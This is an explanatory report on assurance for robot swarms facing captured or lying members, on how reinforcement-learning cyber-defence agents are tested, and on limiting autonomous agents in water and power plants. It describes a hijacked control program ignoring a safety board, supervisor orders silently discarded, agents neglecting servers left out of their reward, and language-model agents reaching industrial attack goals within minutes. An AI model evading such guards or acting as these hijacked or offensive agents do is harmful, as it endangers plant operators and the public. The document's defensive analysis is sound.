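Digital signatures let robots reject messages from outsiders who pretend to be members. They don't help against a captured robot, which has a genuine key, or against a drone that signs a false position because someone has fed its receiver false signals.

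### Three robots are too few

Suppose robot A tells B and C whether to pass a tree on the left or the right. The honest robots must all choose the same side, and if A is honest, they must choose the side it announced. B and C can compare what they heard, but neither can prove what A said.

If A is honest and sends "left" to B and C, C can lie and tell B that A said "right". If A is the liar, it can send "left" to B and "right" to C, and C will truthfully tell B that A said "right". B receives the same messages in both cases, and it has to follow A when A is honest, so it goes left in both. By the same reasoning, C follows A too, so when A lies, B goes left and C goes right. No rule can prevent this, because B has no other information.

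A fourth robot, D, makes agreement possible. A sends its direction to the other three, each of them passes on what it heard to the other two, and each follows the majority of its three reports. If D is the liar, B receives "left" from A, "left" from C and whatever D sends, so it goes left, and so does C. If A is the liar, the other three have the same set of reports and reach the same majority. This takes nine messages instead of the three an honest group would need.

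Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in the early 1980s that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars when messages are unauthenticated, so twenty drones could tolerate six liars. The four-robot procedure assumes that every robot can reach every other and that messages arrive within a known time, which is optimistic for drones behind a hillside.

Signing messages reduces the number of robots needed to tolerate one liar to three, provided that messages arrive on time. C can't forge a signed order from A, and B and C can expose A if they find that it signed two contradictory orders. Poor timing removes much of this benefit. *Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the signed-ledger protocol on its robots tolerates hostile members up to just under half the group if all clocks agree perfectly, but only up to a third if they don't.

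Agreement isn't accuracy, either. If A is honest but its camera has misjudged the tree, all the robots will go the wrong way together.

### Ignoring the extremes

For a quantity such as wind speed, the robots usually need only approximate agreement. Heath LeBlanc and colleagues designed a local rule for this in 2013, known as W-MSR. Each robot discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below it, then averages the rest with its own value. With F = 1, a robot that holds 5 and receives 4, 5.5, 6 and 25 discards the 4 and the 25 and moves to 5.5, whereas averaging all five values would move it to 9.1.

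The honest robots settle on one value within the range of their starting values if no robot has more than F liars among its neighbours and the network is "(2F + 1)-robust". This means that for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot that hears from at least 2F + 1 robots outside its own group. Without enough of these links, two clusters could each discard the other's values as extreme and never agree.

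Every robot therefore needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours, which means three to tolerate one liar and five to tolerate two. This is hard to meet in a sparse swarm. Strobel and colleagues simulated 20 robots with F = 2, but on average each had only 2.4 others in range. Raising that average to five would take about 44 per cent more radio range, or the same robots in about half the area. Even that would not be enough, because the worst-connected robot also needs five neighbours. Drones searching a hillside would have to cover less ground at a time to protect themselves against liars.

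It helps that robots meet new neighbours as they move around. In the simulations, W-MSR tolerated up to three lying robots that always reported no white tiles on a floor that was 75 per cent white. But a single robot that kept creating new identities defeated both W-MSR and plain averaging, because neither rule can detect that several identities belong to the same robot.

### Charging robots to speak

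Strobel and colleagues compared these rules with a blockchain, a ledger that every robot copies and no robot can secretly rewrite. A program on the ledger collects estimates and rejects those too far from the running average. A robot must deposit tokens with each estimate and loses them if the program rejects the estimate. A false identity starts with no tokens, so an attacker gains nothing by creating many identities. The method withstood the false-identity attack, but when the swarm had to decide for itself when to stop, seven liars among the 20 robots left an average error of about 20 percentage points.

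In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tried a similar scheme on 24 real robots, nine of which always reported zero. The median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, although the swarm took longer to settle. Nine is more than a third of 24, but this doesn't contradict the 3f + 1 limit, because that limit has to cover the most damaging lies possible and a constant zero is easy to filter out. The overhead was modest in a ten-hour simulation with 120 robots, where the ledger grew to 73.6 MB and each robot used about 2 kilobytes per second of bandwidth.

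Pacheco and colleagues tested more varied attacks with 12 real robots that had to agree on the colour of a landmark. Up to four attackers reported falsely, stayed silent, did both, or physically got in the way. A vote counts only when robots holding two-thirds of the reputation tokens have reported. A higher threshold would let a smaller group of attackers block a decision by staying silent, while a lower one would let a smaller group outvote the honest robots that had reported.

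With equal tokens, the threshold is eight reports, so four attackers can at most force a tie. One mistake by an honest robot would then give the false reports a five-to-three majority. The 3f + 1 rule would require 13 robots to tolerate four attackers, so this swarm had no margin.

None of the 40 real trials with four attackers produced a wrong agreement. In five of 400 longer simulations, also with four attackers, the swarm reached a wrong agreement and the attackers ended up with over 60 per cent of the tokens. The reputation system normally reduces attackers' influence, but after a wrong decision it rewards them. These five runs are probably the most useful ones for an assurance case, but Pacheco and colleagues leave them out of their plots because they lie outside the design limit.

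New blocks took an average of 5.5 seconds to reach a robot, and the first agreement in the long simulations took about six minutes. These delays are acceptable for mapping pollution, but a drone flying at 10 m/s covers 55 metres in 5.5 seconds, so it can't rely on the blockchain to avoid collisions.

The physical attackers sometimes formed a wall in front of the landmark. They slowed the swarm about as much as the robots that combined lies with silence did, but lost reputation more slowly. Pacheco and colleagues consider physical interference an open problem.

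### Voting robots out

An open swarm, which robots can join during a mission, gives attackers another way in. Zakir and colleagues let robots vote on expelling members. The ledger removes any robot that appears on at least half of the submitted suspect lists and receives at least five votes. Newcomers can't vote until they have contributed one or ten valid estimates, depending on the experiment.

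In the hardest simulation, the swarm began with 12 honest robots, every newcomer was an attacker, and two more arrived for each robot expelled. When ten estimates were required, attackers at times made up as much as 80 per cent of the swarm, but their share fell below a third by the end. When only one was required, attackers voted out all the honest robots in some runs, and the ledger stalled because only the original members could add blocks to it.

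Probation clearly helped, but no new attackers joined in the last 15 minutes of each run, so the recovery came after the attack had stopped. Probation also does not protect against a robot that someone captures after it has earned its vote. The tests with real robots began with eight and grew to at most 24, with one run for each of four settings. Their numbers fell much as they did in simulation.

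The robots checked one another about every eight minutes, and a vote lasted five blocks of at least 15 seconds each. A robot hijacked just after a check could therefore stay a member for more than nine minutes unless something prompted an earlier vote.

Expelling a robot ends its influence over decisions, but a hostile drone has no reason to leave the area. Its former neighbours still have to avoid it, but they now ignore its position messages. Zakir and colleagues found that the votes also expelled some honest robots. In a flying swarm, such a mistake could make a collision more likely.

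### A safeguard outside the software

Agreement rules can't stop a hijacked drone from misusing its own motors. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (2026) describes a design for this problem, called Guarded Swarms, that places hardwired analogue circuits between a vehicle's controller and its motors. The circuits would block or limit any command that broke a fixed rule about, for example, tilt or distance to an obstacle. They run no program, so an intruder on the network can't reprogram them.

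*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the first working version, which is entirely simulated. Two drones and a ground vehicle guard a stretch of coast, and real autopilot software flies the simulated drones. The "analogue" safety board is another program on the same computer, and a physical board is left for future work. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes also moving some of the swarm's coordination rules onto programmable chips, but it is a concept without a complete prototype or measurements.

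The simulation still exposed an important design mistake. At first the board only sent stop commands to the drone's control program and relied on it to obey. When the researchers replaced that program with a hijacked version, it ignored the board and the drone hit a building at nearly 5 m/s in all ten runs. They then put an independent gate between the control program and the autopilot. In ten more runs no unsafe command got through, and the drone stopped about six metres from the building. Ten runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, but the contrast shows that the gate prevented the crashes.

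The gate also stopped a drone that had received a forged mission. The board played no part when the researchers injected false sensor reports of an intruder. The software accepted the reports every time, and the only barrier was the supervisor, which must approve each mission. In this test, the supervisor was a script.

An earlier version failed without an attacker. A software mistake sent both drones after the same target, and they collided because each had only one distance sensor, which faced forward, and neither detected the other. Hardware can't enforce a safe distance from something its sensors don't detect. An attacker who physically captures a drone might also tamper with its board.

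### When protection causes the danger

Borghoff and colleagues found a conflict between safety and security in the board's clock. As a safety rule, the board blocks all movement if its sensor data are too old. But when the researchers held the clock at zero, the board treated healthy sensors as out of date and grounded the vehicle in all ten runs. When they froze the clock at a plausible later time, the board never detected that the sensors had stopped reporting. They recommend an independent timer that an attacker can't manipulate.

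Authentication creates a similar conflict because it takes time. Suppose two drones fly towards each other at 10 m/s each, and both brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. Each needs 13 metres to stop, so they must start reacting when they are 26 metres apart. If checking signatures adds 0.1 seconds, the distance rises to 28 metres. Engineers can allow for a fixed delay, but a flood of junk messages could overload a small computer with signature checks and hold up a genuine warning.

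One option is to let a drone act on an unverified warning, but only by becoming more cautious. It might slow down immediately and return to full speed if the signature turns out to be invalid. This protects it from delays in checking the signature, but it also lets anyone with a transmitter slow the swarm. Limiting how long an unverified message can affect a drone would reduce the damage, but the drone might then ignore a real warning from another drone whose key has failed.

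Under AERoS, operators should have an emergency stop that shuts down every robot at once, and that command is an obvious target. An intruder can use it if it needs no authentication, but if it needs a password or key, the operator may not have it when somebody is in danger.

How tightly to restrict a stop command depends on what stopping does. A stop button on a slow cloakroom robot can reasonably work for anyone, since a false stop usually causes only delay. A radio command that cuts the motors of twenty drones needs strong authentication, because the falling drones can kill someone. A command to land at separate, preselected places could be easier to give, but it would still need protection, since repeated false landings would end the search.

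### One case for both arguments

If safety and security engineers write separate assurance cases, each case can depend on something the other team is free to change. The safety case might depend on neighbours reporting their positions correctly, while the security case shows only that messages come from genuine members. Both cases could be sound, and a captured drone could still cause a collision by reporting a false position as a genuine member.

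A joint case would turn the safety team's assumption into a claim that needs its own evidence. For the hillside search, its context would describe the attacker, who might be able to capture up to six of the twenty drones and jam the radio, but not alter the safety boards. The argument could then have three branches:

- When every drone is honest, the evidence is the usual analysis of braking, sensor error and message loss.
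- With up to six hostile drones, the team must also show that the agreement rule's conditions hold in the air, and that honest drones check reported positions against their own sensors.
- With more than six hostile drones, or no radio, the argument can't rely on messages at all. It has to rest on each drone's sensors, its speed limit and a safeguard outside the software.

The case should include a limit of the third branch, which is that no speed limit protects a drone from a hostile one that keeps coming. Two honest drones flying head-on can stop in time if neither exceeds about 5.7 m/s, assuming each detects the other at 10 metres, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s². For a hostile drone, the team would need to show that its target can dodge, or that wreckage would not fall on people.

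Each figure that both teams use should appear once, with links to every claim that depends on it. The 0.1 seconds for checking signatures is a security figure, but it supports the safety claim that 28 metres is enough. If a security update doubles that time, the required distance becomes 30 metres and the team has to reopen the safety claim before the drones fly.

The figure of six hostile drones needs the same scrutiny. It may be reasonable if an attacker has to catch drones one at a time. But if all twenty run the same program, a flaw that lets an attacker take over one drone remotely could also be used to take over the other nineteen. The team would need evidence that this can't happen, such as real differences between the drones' software. Otherwise, they should treat a remote attack as a threat to the whole swarm and address it under the third branch of the case.

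## How are autonomous cyber defence agents tested?

A security argument for the water utility's agent needs evidence of how the agent behaves during an attack, but no operator would let intruders into a working plant to collect it. Researchers therefore rely on cyber gyms. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) states that the evidence for defenders trained by reinforcement learning comes almost entirely from simulators and small emulated testbeds.

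### How a defender learns

A gym divides time into steps. At each step the defender receives an observation, chooses an action and earns a reward. According to *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, the observation is usually a list of numbers, such as one bit per machine showing whether a sensor has flagged it. The actions include scanning a machine, blocking traffic and restoring a machine from a clean copy. The reward might be −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for doing nothing.

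A simulated attacker tries to spread through the network. Better gyms also simulate ordinary users, whose harmless traffic the defender may misread.

The defender starts out acting more or less at random. A training algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts it repeatedly so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely. The aim is to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

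where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, trained their agents for about a million steps with γ at 0.97. At that setting, a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 5 per cent of an immediate one, so the agent has little reason to prepare for an intruder who waits.

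The points also determine how likely an intrusion must be before the agent should disrupt people by restoring a machine, though whoever wrote the reward may not have noticed they were setting this threshold. If an intruder would stay on a machine for ten steps and lose the agent 20 points, and a restore would lose it one, restoring gives a better expected score whenever the chance of an intruder is above about 5 per cent.

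### The main gyms

CybORG is the simulator used in the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests run by TTCP, a defence research partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* announcement dates the first three to August 2021, April 2022 and September 2022. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first two as involving a small company network and the third a network of drones. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, supported the development of two other widely used training environments, Yawning Titan and PrimAITE.

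| Gym | What it simulates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yawning Titan | Connected nodes, each either compromised or not | Almost everything that runs on a real machine |
| PrimAITE | Machines that need to exchange information, with preset patterns of normal and hostile activity | Real device software and configuration commands |
| CybORG, as used in CAGE 2 | 13 machines in three subnets, with an attacker seeking an operational server | Other network layouts and attackers that adapt |
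| CybORG, as used in CAGE 4 | Several connected networks with users and false alarms | Real device software and configuration commands |

None of the four test environments simulates pumps. In CAGE 2, the defender loses ten points for each step in which the attacker disrupts the operational server. This penalty is the same at every step, whereas a real water utility could tolerate losing its pump controls for an hour when the water tower was full but might not when it was nearly empty.

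Simulators also give agents unrealistic information and timing. *Building Better Environments*, which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, warns against "magic" observations, such as a reading that reveals whether a machine is compromised. No real sensor provides that, so an agent that relies on it will fail outside the gym. Most gyms also make attacker and defender take turns, although real attackers can act at any time.

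### Five agents in CAGE 4

In *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues designed the fourth challenge to test whether a team of agents could defend a large company network, because single agents scale poorly. Two agents defend the two security zones of one deployed network, and two more defend those of a second. A fifth agent defends the headquarters and public services, which make up three subnets. Each subnet has up to 16 machines.

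The attacker starts in a contractor's undefended network. Once it has a foothold elsewhere, it can attack several subnets at once. Each defender can observe only its own segment, through alerts that include false alarms and miss some attacks, but it can send the other defenders eight-bit messages. Actions take time, and an agent that restores a machine can do nothing else for five steps.

An episode lasts 500 steps and has three phases. One deployed network becomes more important in the second phase, and the other in the third. The team loses points when users lose work or can't reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts operations. All five agents receive the same reward, so an agent may lose points for a failure in a segment it can't observe. The final score is the average over 100 episodes, and a score closer to zero is better.

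| Defender | Average score |
|---|---|
| No defence | −6,650 |
| Random actions | −5,150 |
| Five standard PPO agents | −2,825 |
| One agent copied to all five segments (Dudman and Bull) | −2,048 |
| KEEP | −194 |
| H-MARL Expert | −130 |

KEEP and H-MARL Expert are the two CAGE 4 defenders with publicly released code and trained models, so other researchers use them for comparison. KEEP represents the network as a graph, while H-MARL Expert divides the job between higher-level and lower-level policies. Both clearly score better than doing nothing in this simulator, but smaller differences in score are much harder to interpret.

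### What the points measure

Rice and colleagues reran both defenders and reproduced their published scores, but found that each score was uncertain by about ten points either way. The official test script fixes the random events in the network but not the agent's random choices. The first two entries on the challenge's leaderboard were 4.65 points apart, so their order could be due to chance.

Training adds more variation. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from scratch three times, using a repaired version of its training program, the results ranged from −317 to −190. A team that retrains its agent every month therefore cannot assume that each version will perform like the one it tested.

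The simulator also deducts a point each time a defender restores a machine, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the challenge's instructions. This penalty accounts for 41 per cent of KEEP's loss and, in the audit's paired runs, for 40 of the 51 points separating KEEP from H-MARL. H-MARL therefore leads mostly because it restores machines less often, and only slightly because the attacker does less damage. Fewer restores may be a real advantage for users, but a reader of the leaderboard would probably take H-MARL's lead for better security.

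If a supervisor gives an order while an agent is still busy with its last action, the simulator discards the order without warning. It still deducts a point if the discarded order was a restore. Rice and colleagues tested this with a scripted supervisor facing a harsher attacker. Only 60.5 per cent of its orders to KEEP's agents took effect, and only 35.8 per cent of those to H-MARL's. Waiting until the agent was free improved the average score by 173 points for KEEP and 316 for H-MARL. Researchers studying human oversight in this simulator could easily attribute poor results to the supervisor's judgement when the cause was discarded orders.

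### An attacker that never changes

In the first CAGE challenge, the defenders faced two active attackers and a third that did nothing. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that the winning team trained one policy against each active attacker and another to choose between those two policies. This approach worked well in the challenge, but its success is no evidence of how it would perform against any other attacker.

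A defender can perform much worse when an attacker behaves differently, even if the attacker has no new techniques. Rice and colleagues kept the CAGE 4 attacker's list of actions but made the attacker more direct. In some situations, the chance that it would try to break into a machine it had scanned rose from 50 to 80 per cent, and the chance that it would try to take full control of a machine it had entered rose from 50 to 90 per cent. It also returned more often to machines it already controlled. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points and H-MARL's from 136 to 843.

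*Building Better Environments* recommends varied attackers that can switch strategy and, where feasible, learn alongside the defender. Cheah, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, decided against a learning attacker for their simulated convoy of military lorries because they worried that the two sides would specialise in beating each other and neglect everything else. That is a fair concern about training, but for testing it seems better to include at least one attacker that has studied the finished defender, because a real attacker may do the same.

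### What an average hides

*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the winning agent in that first challenge averaged −8.09 over 100 steps against the attacker that heads straight for the operational server. An agent loses ten points for each step with that server compromised, so, according to the paper, "on average, the operational server is never compromised".

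The average doesn't establish this. Suppose the server was compromised for ten steps in 50 of the 1,000 test episodes, costing 100 points each time, and the other 950 episodes cost 3.25 points each. The average would be

(50 × 100 + 950 × 3.25) / 1,000 ≈ 8.09

and one attack in twenty would have succeeded. The real results may have been much better than this, but the published average can't distinguish between the two.

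One remedy is to report the average of the worst 5 per cent of episodes, called the conditional value at risk. In the invented example it is −100. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, used this measure to compare ways of rewarding a defender. They trained 25 agents for each combination of reward, network size and turn order, then tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. To make the comparison fair, they ignored the rewards and counted compromised machines, including any the defender had cleaned up before the end of a step.

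Most gyms use detailed rewards, with separate penalties for many events and actions. Bates and colleagues found that simpler rewards usually worked better. In Yawning Titan networks of 50 nodes, agents trained with a detailed reward had an average of 16.1 nodes compromised. The average was 6.6 for agents that gained a point whenever no node was compromised and lost one only when all were. Agents penalised only for total defeat did worst, with an average of 26.8 nodes compromised, because a defender rarely suffers total defeat once it improves, so it stops learning.

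The order of moves mattered even more. When the attacker always moved first, agents trained with the best simple reward kept the average to 0.9 compromised nodes out of 50. The average rose to 18 when the order was randomised in both training and testing. The best of the 25 agents still kept it to 0.94, so the same training method produced both excellent and very poor defenders.

Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards produce lower-risk agents, but their results on a faster version of CAGE 2 are less reassuring:

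| Result in the CAGE 2 network | Simple reward | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of compromised machines | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Same measure in the worst 5 per cent of cases | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Times the attacker gained full control of an office server or similar machine, per episode | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Disruptions of the operational server, per episode | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The simple reward was much better at confining the attacker to ordinary users' machines, which have the fewest privileges. But it also let the attacker disrupt the operational server about nine times as often, an increase that Bates and colleagues call slight. An office might reasonably accept that trade-off, but a water utility probably shouldn't, because the operational server is this network's closest equivalent to the utility's pump controls.

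### New networks and new priorities

Most trained defenders work on only one network, because their observations and actions are listed separately for each machine. Adding a laptop changes the size of both lists, so the agent needs retraining. Dudman and Bull avoid this by converting the network into a graph and summarising it in 70 numbers, however many machines it has. The agent then chooses among five general actions, such as "restore the most compromised machine", and a separate program uses the alerts to pick the machine.

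One such agent, copied to all five CAGE 4 segments, lost about 28 per cent fewer points than five standard PPO agents. It acted in only 6 to 7 per cent of steps, compared with about a third for the standard agents. But it had trained on those same segments, so the test shows that one agent can handle networks of several sizes, not how it would perform on an unfamiliar network. It also lost more than ten times as many points as KEEP, although KEEP was designed specifically for the contest.

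Priorities can change too. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) added database, login and web servers to CAGE 2 but left them out of the reward. A standard PPO agent earned the highest reward of any method but failed to protect the added servers. This follows from the experiment's design, but a company could accidentally leave something it needs out of the reward.

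To correct the agent without retraining, Mujtaba and colleagues mix its policy with a second one that favours the neglected servers:

π = (1 − α)π_reward + απ_servers

With α at 0.5, the agent in effect chose between the two policies at random at each step, with equal probability, and its action served the new priority in about 51 per cent of steps. With α at 1, its action almost always did, but the agent earned less reward. A new agent trained with a bonus for protecting the servers reached 91 per cent on the original 16 machines, but did much worse as the network grew towards 61.

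Their adaptive version sets α to 1 when an attacker has hit one of the servers and to 0 otherwise. When the priority was confidentiality or data integrity, it reduced damage to almost nothing within 20 steps. Keeping services available was harder because it involved all three kinds of server. The adaptive agent reacts only after the first hit. This may be acceptable for a web server, but it is a poor rule for chlorine dosing. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest switching α at early signs of an attack instead.

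### The British programme

Dstl's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which began in 2021, tried to move trained defence agents out of simple simulators. Besides the simulators Yawning Titan and PrimAITE, it built an emulated environment called Imaginary Yak and a more realistic one, PalisAIDE, which combines virtual machines with physical hardware. *Building Better Environments* cites a report that transferring an agent from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE had some success but took a lot of engineering.

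By August 2024 the programme had encouraging results. In PrimAITE, a PPO agent performed about as well as a set of rules written with an experienced human defender, beating them in about half of cases. The agent also coped with an accidental network misconfiguration that the rules missed. On a simulated ship with controls for propulsion and chilled water, teams of agents found winning strategies more than 95 per cent of the time, even when a quarter of alerts never reached them.

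Another agent defended a physical testbed of sensors, servers, laptops and a small robot against a real attack. When the attacker set up a hidden control channel, scanned the network and tried to guess passwords, the agent blocked the connections involved, and the researchers judged its choices comparable to a person's. This is evidence that the approach can work on real equipment, but a few examples aren't enough to estimate a failure rate. The programme's agents had successfully defended networks of up to about twenty machines, with preliminary results on fifty, while real networks often have thousands.

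The programme's test criteria went beyond average reward to include whether an agent could handle unfamiliar networks and attackers, explain its actions and avoid introducing new weaknesses. The full evaluation framework was still in development in 2024. One project measured exploitability, which is how much an attacker gains by switching to the best attack a search can find against the current defender. On CAGE 2, exploitability fell from 39.5 to −12.5, meaning that the search could no longer find a better attack, although a stronger search might.

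The convoy project scored its agents on the convoy's deliveries. Each lorry earned five points for arriving on time with its cargo, four for arriving late with it, and none for never arriving. In the main test, a hijacked component sent false positions to divert the convoy. Even after the false messages were blocked, the navigation system's noise filter rejected the true position as too far from the false one, so a second agent had to reset the system. Cheah and colleagues report that their agents learned to do this.

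A mission score is closer to what people care about than a count of infected machines, but it can still leave out safety. For example, a lorry that hit somebody but arrived on time would get full marks. Cheah and colleagues warn that a defence could block engine-control messages, and that a genuine emergency-brake signal always looks unusual.

### Trained agents and language models

Language-model defenders need no training on a particular network, and they can write real device commands. In *COHORT*, one copy of a model suggests a defence against a past attack, another writes the commands and a third criticises them. The system then replays the attack on an emulated network running real firewall, switch and router software.

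The tests covered 1,782 attempts across several versions of the system and three networks. The full team's defences succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10.7 per cent for a single agent using the same model. A defence counted as successful if it reduced the attack's progress, even without stopping it, and if a ping inside the network and a request to a website still worked. These were the only connections checked, so a firewall rule that cut operators off from their pumps might pass both checks. Combining successful defences cut the attacker's completed steps by 52 per cent, with no further gain after the fourth defence.

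These percentages aren't comparable with CAGE scores because a CAGE defender must respond at every step to an attack it can only partly observe, while *COHORT* works against a known attack and can test its response beforehand. In the AICA Challenge, a separate cyber defence contest, the only team to qualify added language models to a hand-written agent to make decisions. The combined system scored about the same as the hand-written agent alone.

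Trained agents have an advantage for assurance because they choose from a fixed list of actions. CAGE 2 allows 145, so an engineer can check them all and remove the dangerous ones. That isn't possible with a language model's commands, but an engineer can read a firewall rule the model proposes before it takes effect, and *COHORT* leaves deployment to people. On present evidence, language models look better suited to proposing defences that people can rehearse and review, and small trained agents to fast responses from a short list.

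### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor deciding whether to trust the utility's agent needs results that a single score can't supply.

| Question | Useful measure |
|---|---|
| How bad are the bad episodes? | The average of the worst 5 per cent, and a separate count of each unacceptable event |
| What happens to ordinary users? | Healthy machines isolated or restored per day, and hours of lost service |
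| Does the result depend on the attacker? | Results for each attacker, including one trained against the finished agent |
| Was this agent a lucky one? | The spread across many independent training runs |
| Does timing matter? | Results with random turn order and with late or missing alerts |
| Can people overrule it? | The share of orders that take effect, and how long they take |
| Does it work outside the gym? | The same measures on real device software, connected to real or simulated plant equipment |

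The count of healthy machines is particularly important. Rice and colleagues report that only 45.6 per cent of KEEP's restores were correct by the criterion its designers use. An assessor would also need to know how the designers define "correct", because judging the same restores against the true state of the network gives a different figure.

If the utility's agent never isolates the last working control station in 1,000 simulated episodes of 500 steps, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of that mistake is below about 0.3 per cent per episode. If each step represents one minute, the agent could still make the mistake as often as once in about 2,800 hours, or roughly every four months of continuous attack.

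Most of the time, however, the agent would face no attack, and isolating anything then would be a mistake. The assessor should also ask for long tests with no attacker but with software updates, new laptops and engineers working at three in the morning. The first CAGE challenge included an attacker that did nothing, and the winning agent scored zero against it, the best possible score. A useful version of that test would need users and false alarms as messy as those on the utility's own network.

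## What would justify letting an agent act inside a power or water system?

Even with good test results, a water utility would have to decide what its agent may do without human approval. Requiring a person to approve every action may give an intruder time to reach the pumps, but an agent acting alone may stop the pumps by mistake when there is no intruder.

### Sixteen minutes

The argument for automatic containment is speed. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warns in its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that attackers now use toolkits in which language-model agents carry out stages of an intrusion. CISA has responded to many such incidents in government agencies and critical infrastructure. The toolkits exploit the same weaknesses as before, but they let attackers work faster and target more organisations.

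The consultancy Booz Allen tested how fast such an attack could be. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the test, which used a mock factory with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robot arm. The testers told the AI models only which network addresses to look at, and the models achieved all eight of the firm's attack goals. In one run, a model began acting on the part of the network that controls the machinery little more than 16 minutes after breaking in. A model also found a gateway with live, logged-in connections to fourteen devices, so access to the gateway gave it access to all of them.

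A utility with one engineer on call at night can't count on an answer within 16 minutes. The possible harm is also serious. Pogorelec reports that attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states over six months, causing pressure loss and flooding. Wrongly disconnecting a billing computer for an hour is minor by comparison.

The case for caution is that an agent gives a vital service a new way to fail. Attackers also have reason to hijack an agent that controls a network. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It recommends assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly, and putting reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

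A utility can also slow attackers down without an agent. Booz Allen's models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols. CISA's advice begins with taking machines off the internet, installing security updates and dividing up networks.

The 16 minutes came from a single run in one firm's laboratory, and a better-kept plant might resist an attack for longer. The result is still a reason to worry that attackers may outpace a night shift. CISA wants organisations to designate people who can carry out containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested, but it does not call for automatic containment. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, summarises this approach as "advance authorization". An agent could work under the same kind of authorisation if the utility could show which actions are safe enough to approve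 in advance.

### What the agencies asked for in 2025

The most specific official advice for industrial plants is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote together. Its four principles are voluntary.

"Understand AI" covers what can go wrong and whether staff could cope. Models become less accurate as a plant changes, false alarms distract operators, and people who rely on automation forget how to run equipment by hand. The agencies want operators to practise checking an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.

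"Consider AI Use in the OT Domain" means checking whether an established tool would do the job before choosing AI. A utility should also negotiate control over when its suppliers' AI features are on. Where possible, the plant should send data out to the AI system so it doesn't need permanent access to the plant.

The third principle, on governance and assurance, covers responsibilities and testing. Tests should start on dedicated equipment and move to realistic copies of the plant that include real hardware before anyone tries the AI system in production. The utility should also set thresholds for returning to a system without AI.

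The fourth principle concerns oversight and failsafes. The agencies ask for logs that distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines, and for a way to bypass or replace the AI when it fails. They advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. They also want operators to compare the numbers of false alarms and real events.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. Yet they list autonomous defence among the systems that run on a company's business networks. Isolating an operator's workstation can be both a security decision and a safety decision. The guidance doesn't resolve this overlap or give an acceptable failure rate, so the utility has to resolve the overlap and set a rate in its own assurance case.

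### Zones, conduits and the shutdown system

IEC 62443, the main series of security standards for industrial control systems, offers a way to limit where an agent can act. Engineers divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs. The communication paths between zones, called conduits, each have their own protection. Engineers also give each zone a target security level, from 1 (protection against accidental or casual misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources).

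The water utility might have separate zones for its offices, the operators' screens, the pump controllers and the safety shutdown system. The conduit between the screens and the offices might carry flow reports out to the offices and let in only updates that a technician has checked.

A defence agent can undo this separation. If its server holds passwords for machines in every zone, an intruder who takes over the server can get around every firewall. The agent therefore belongs in its own zone, with one narrow conduit to a gate. The gate is a small, separate program that controls the network switches, accepts only a few commands and checks each against fixed rules. It serves the same purpose as a run-time monitor on a drone.

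The agent should have no communication path into the shutdown system. That system has its own sensors, controller and valves, and stops the dosing when a reading passes a limit, whatever the operators and their software are doing. IEC 62443 requires designers to separate safety equipment from other equipment, physically or logically, or to treat the combined zone as safety-related.

Suppose the agent's mistakes cause dangerous dosing once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, they happen together about once in 10,000 years. If one in 100 of those mistakes also disables the shutdown system, they happen together about once in 900 years.

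In 2017 intruders used malware called TRITON to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and the plant shut down when the controllers tripped. An agent with access to such controllers would give intruders another way in.

Some dependencies are easy to miss. If the shutdown controller reads the tank level through a switch that the agent can turn off, the agent can cut off the controller's data. Engineers can look for these dependencies by disconnecting everything the agent may isolate and checking that each shutdown still works.

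### An agent that resets water tanks

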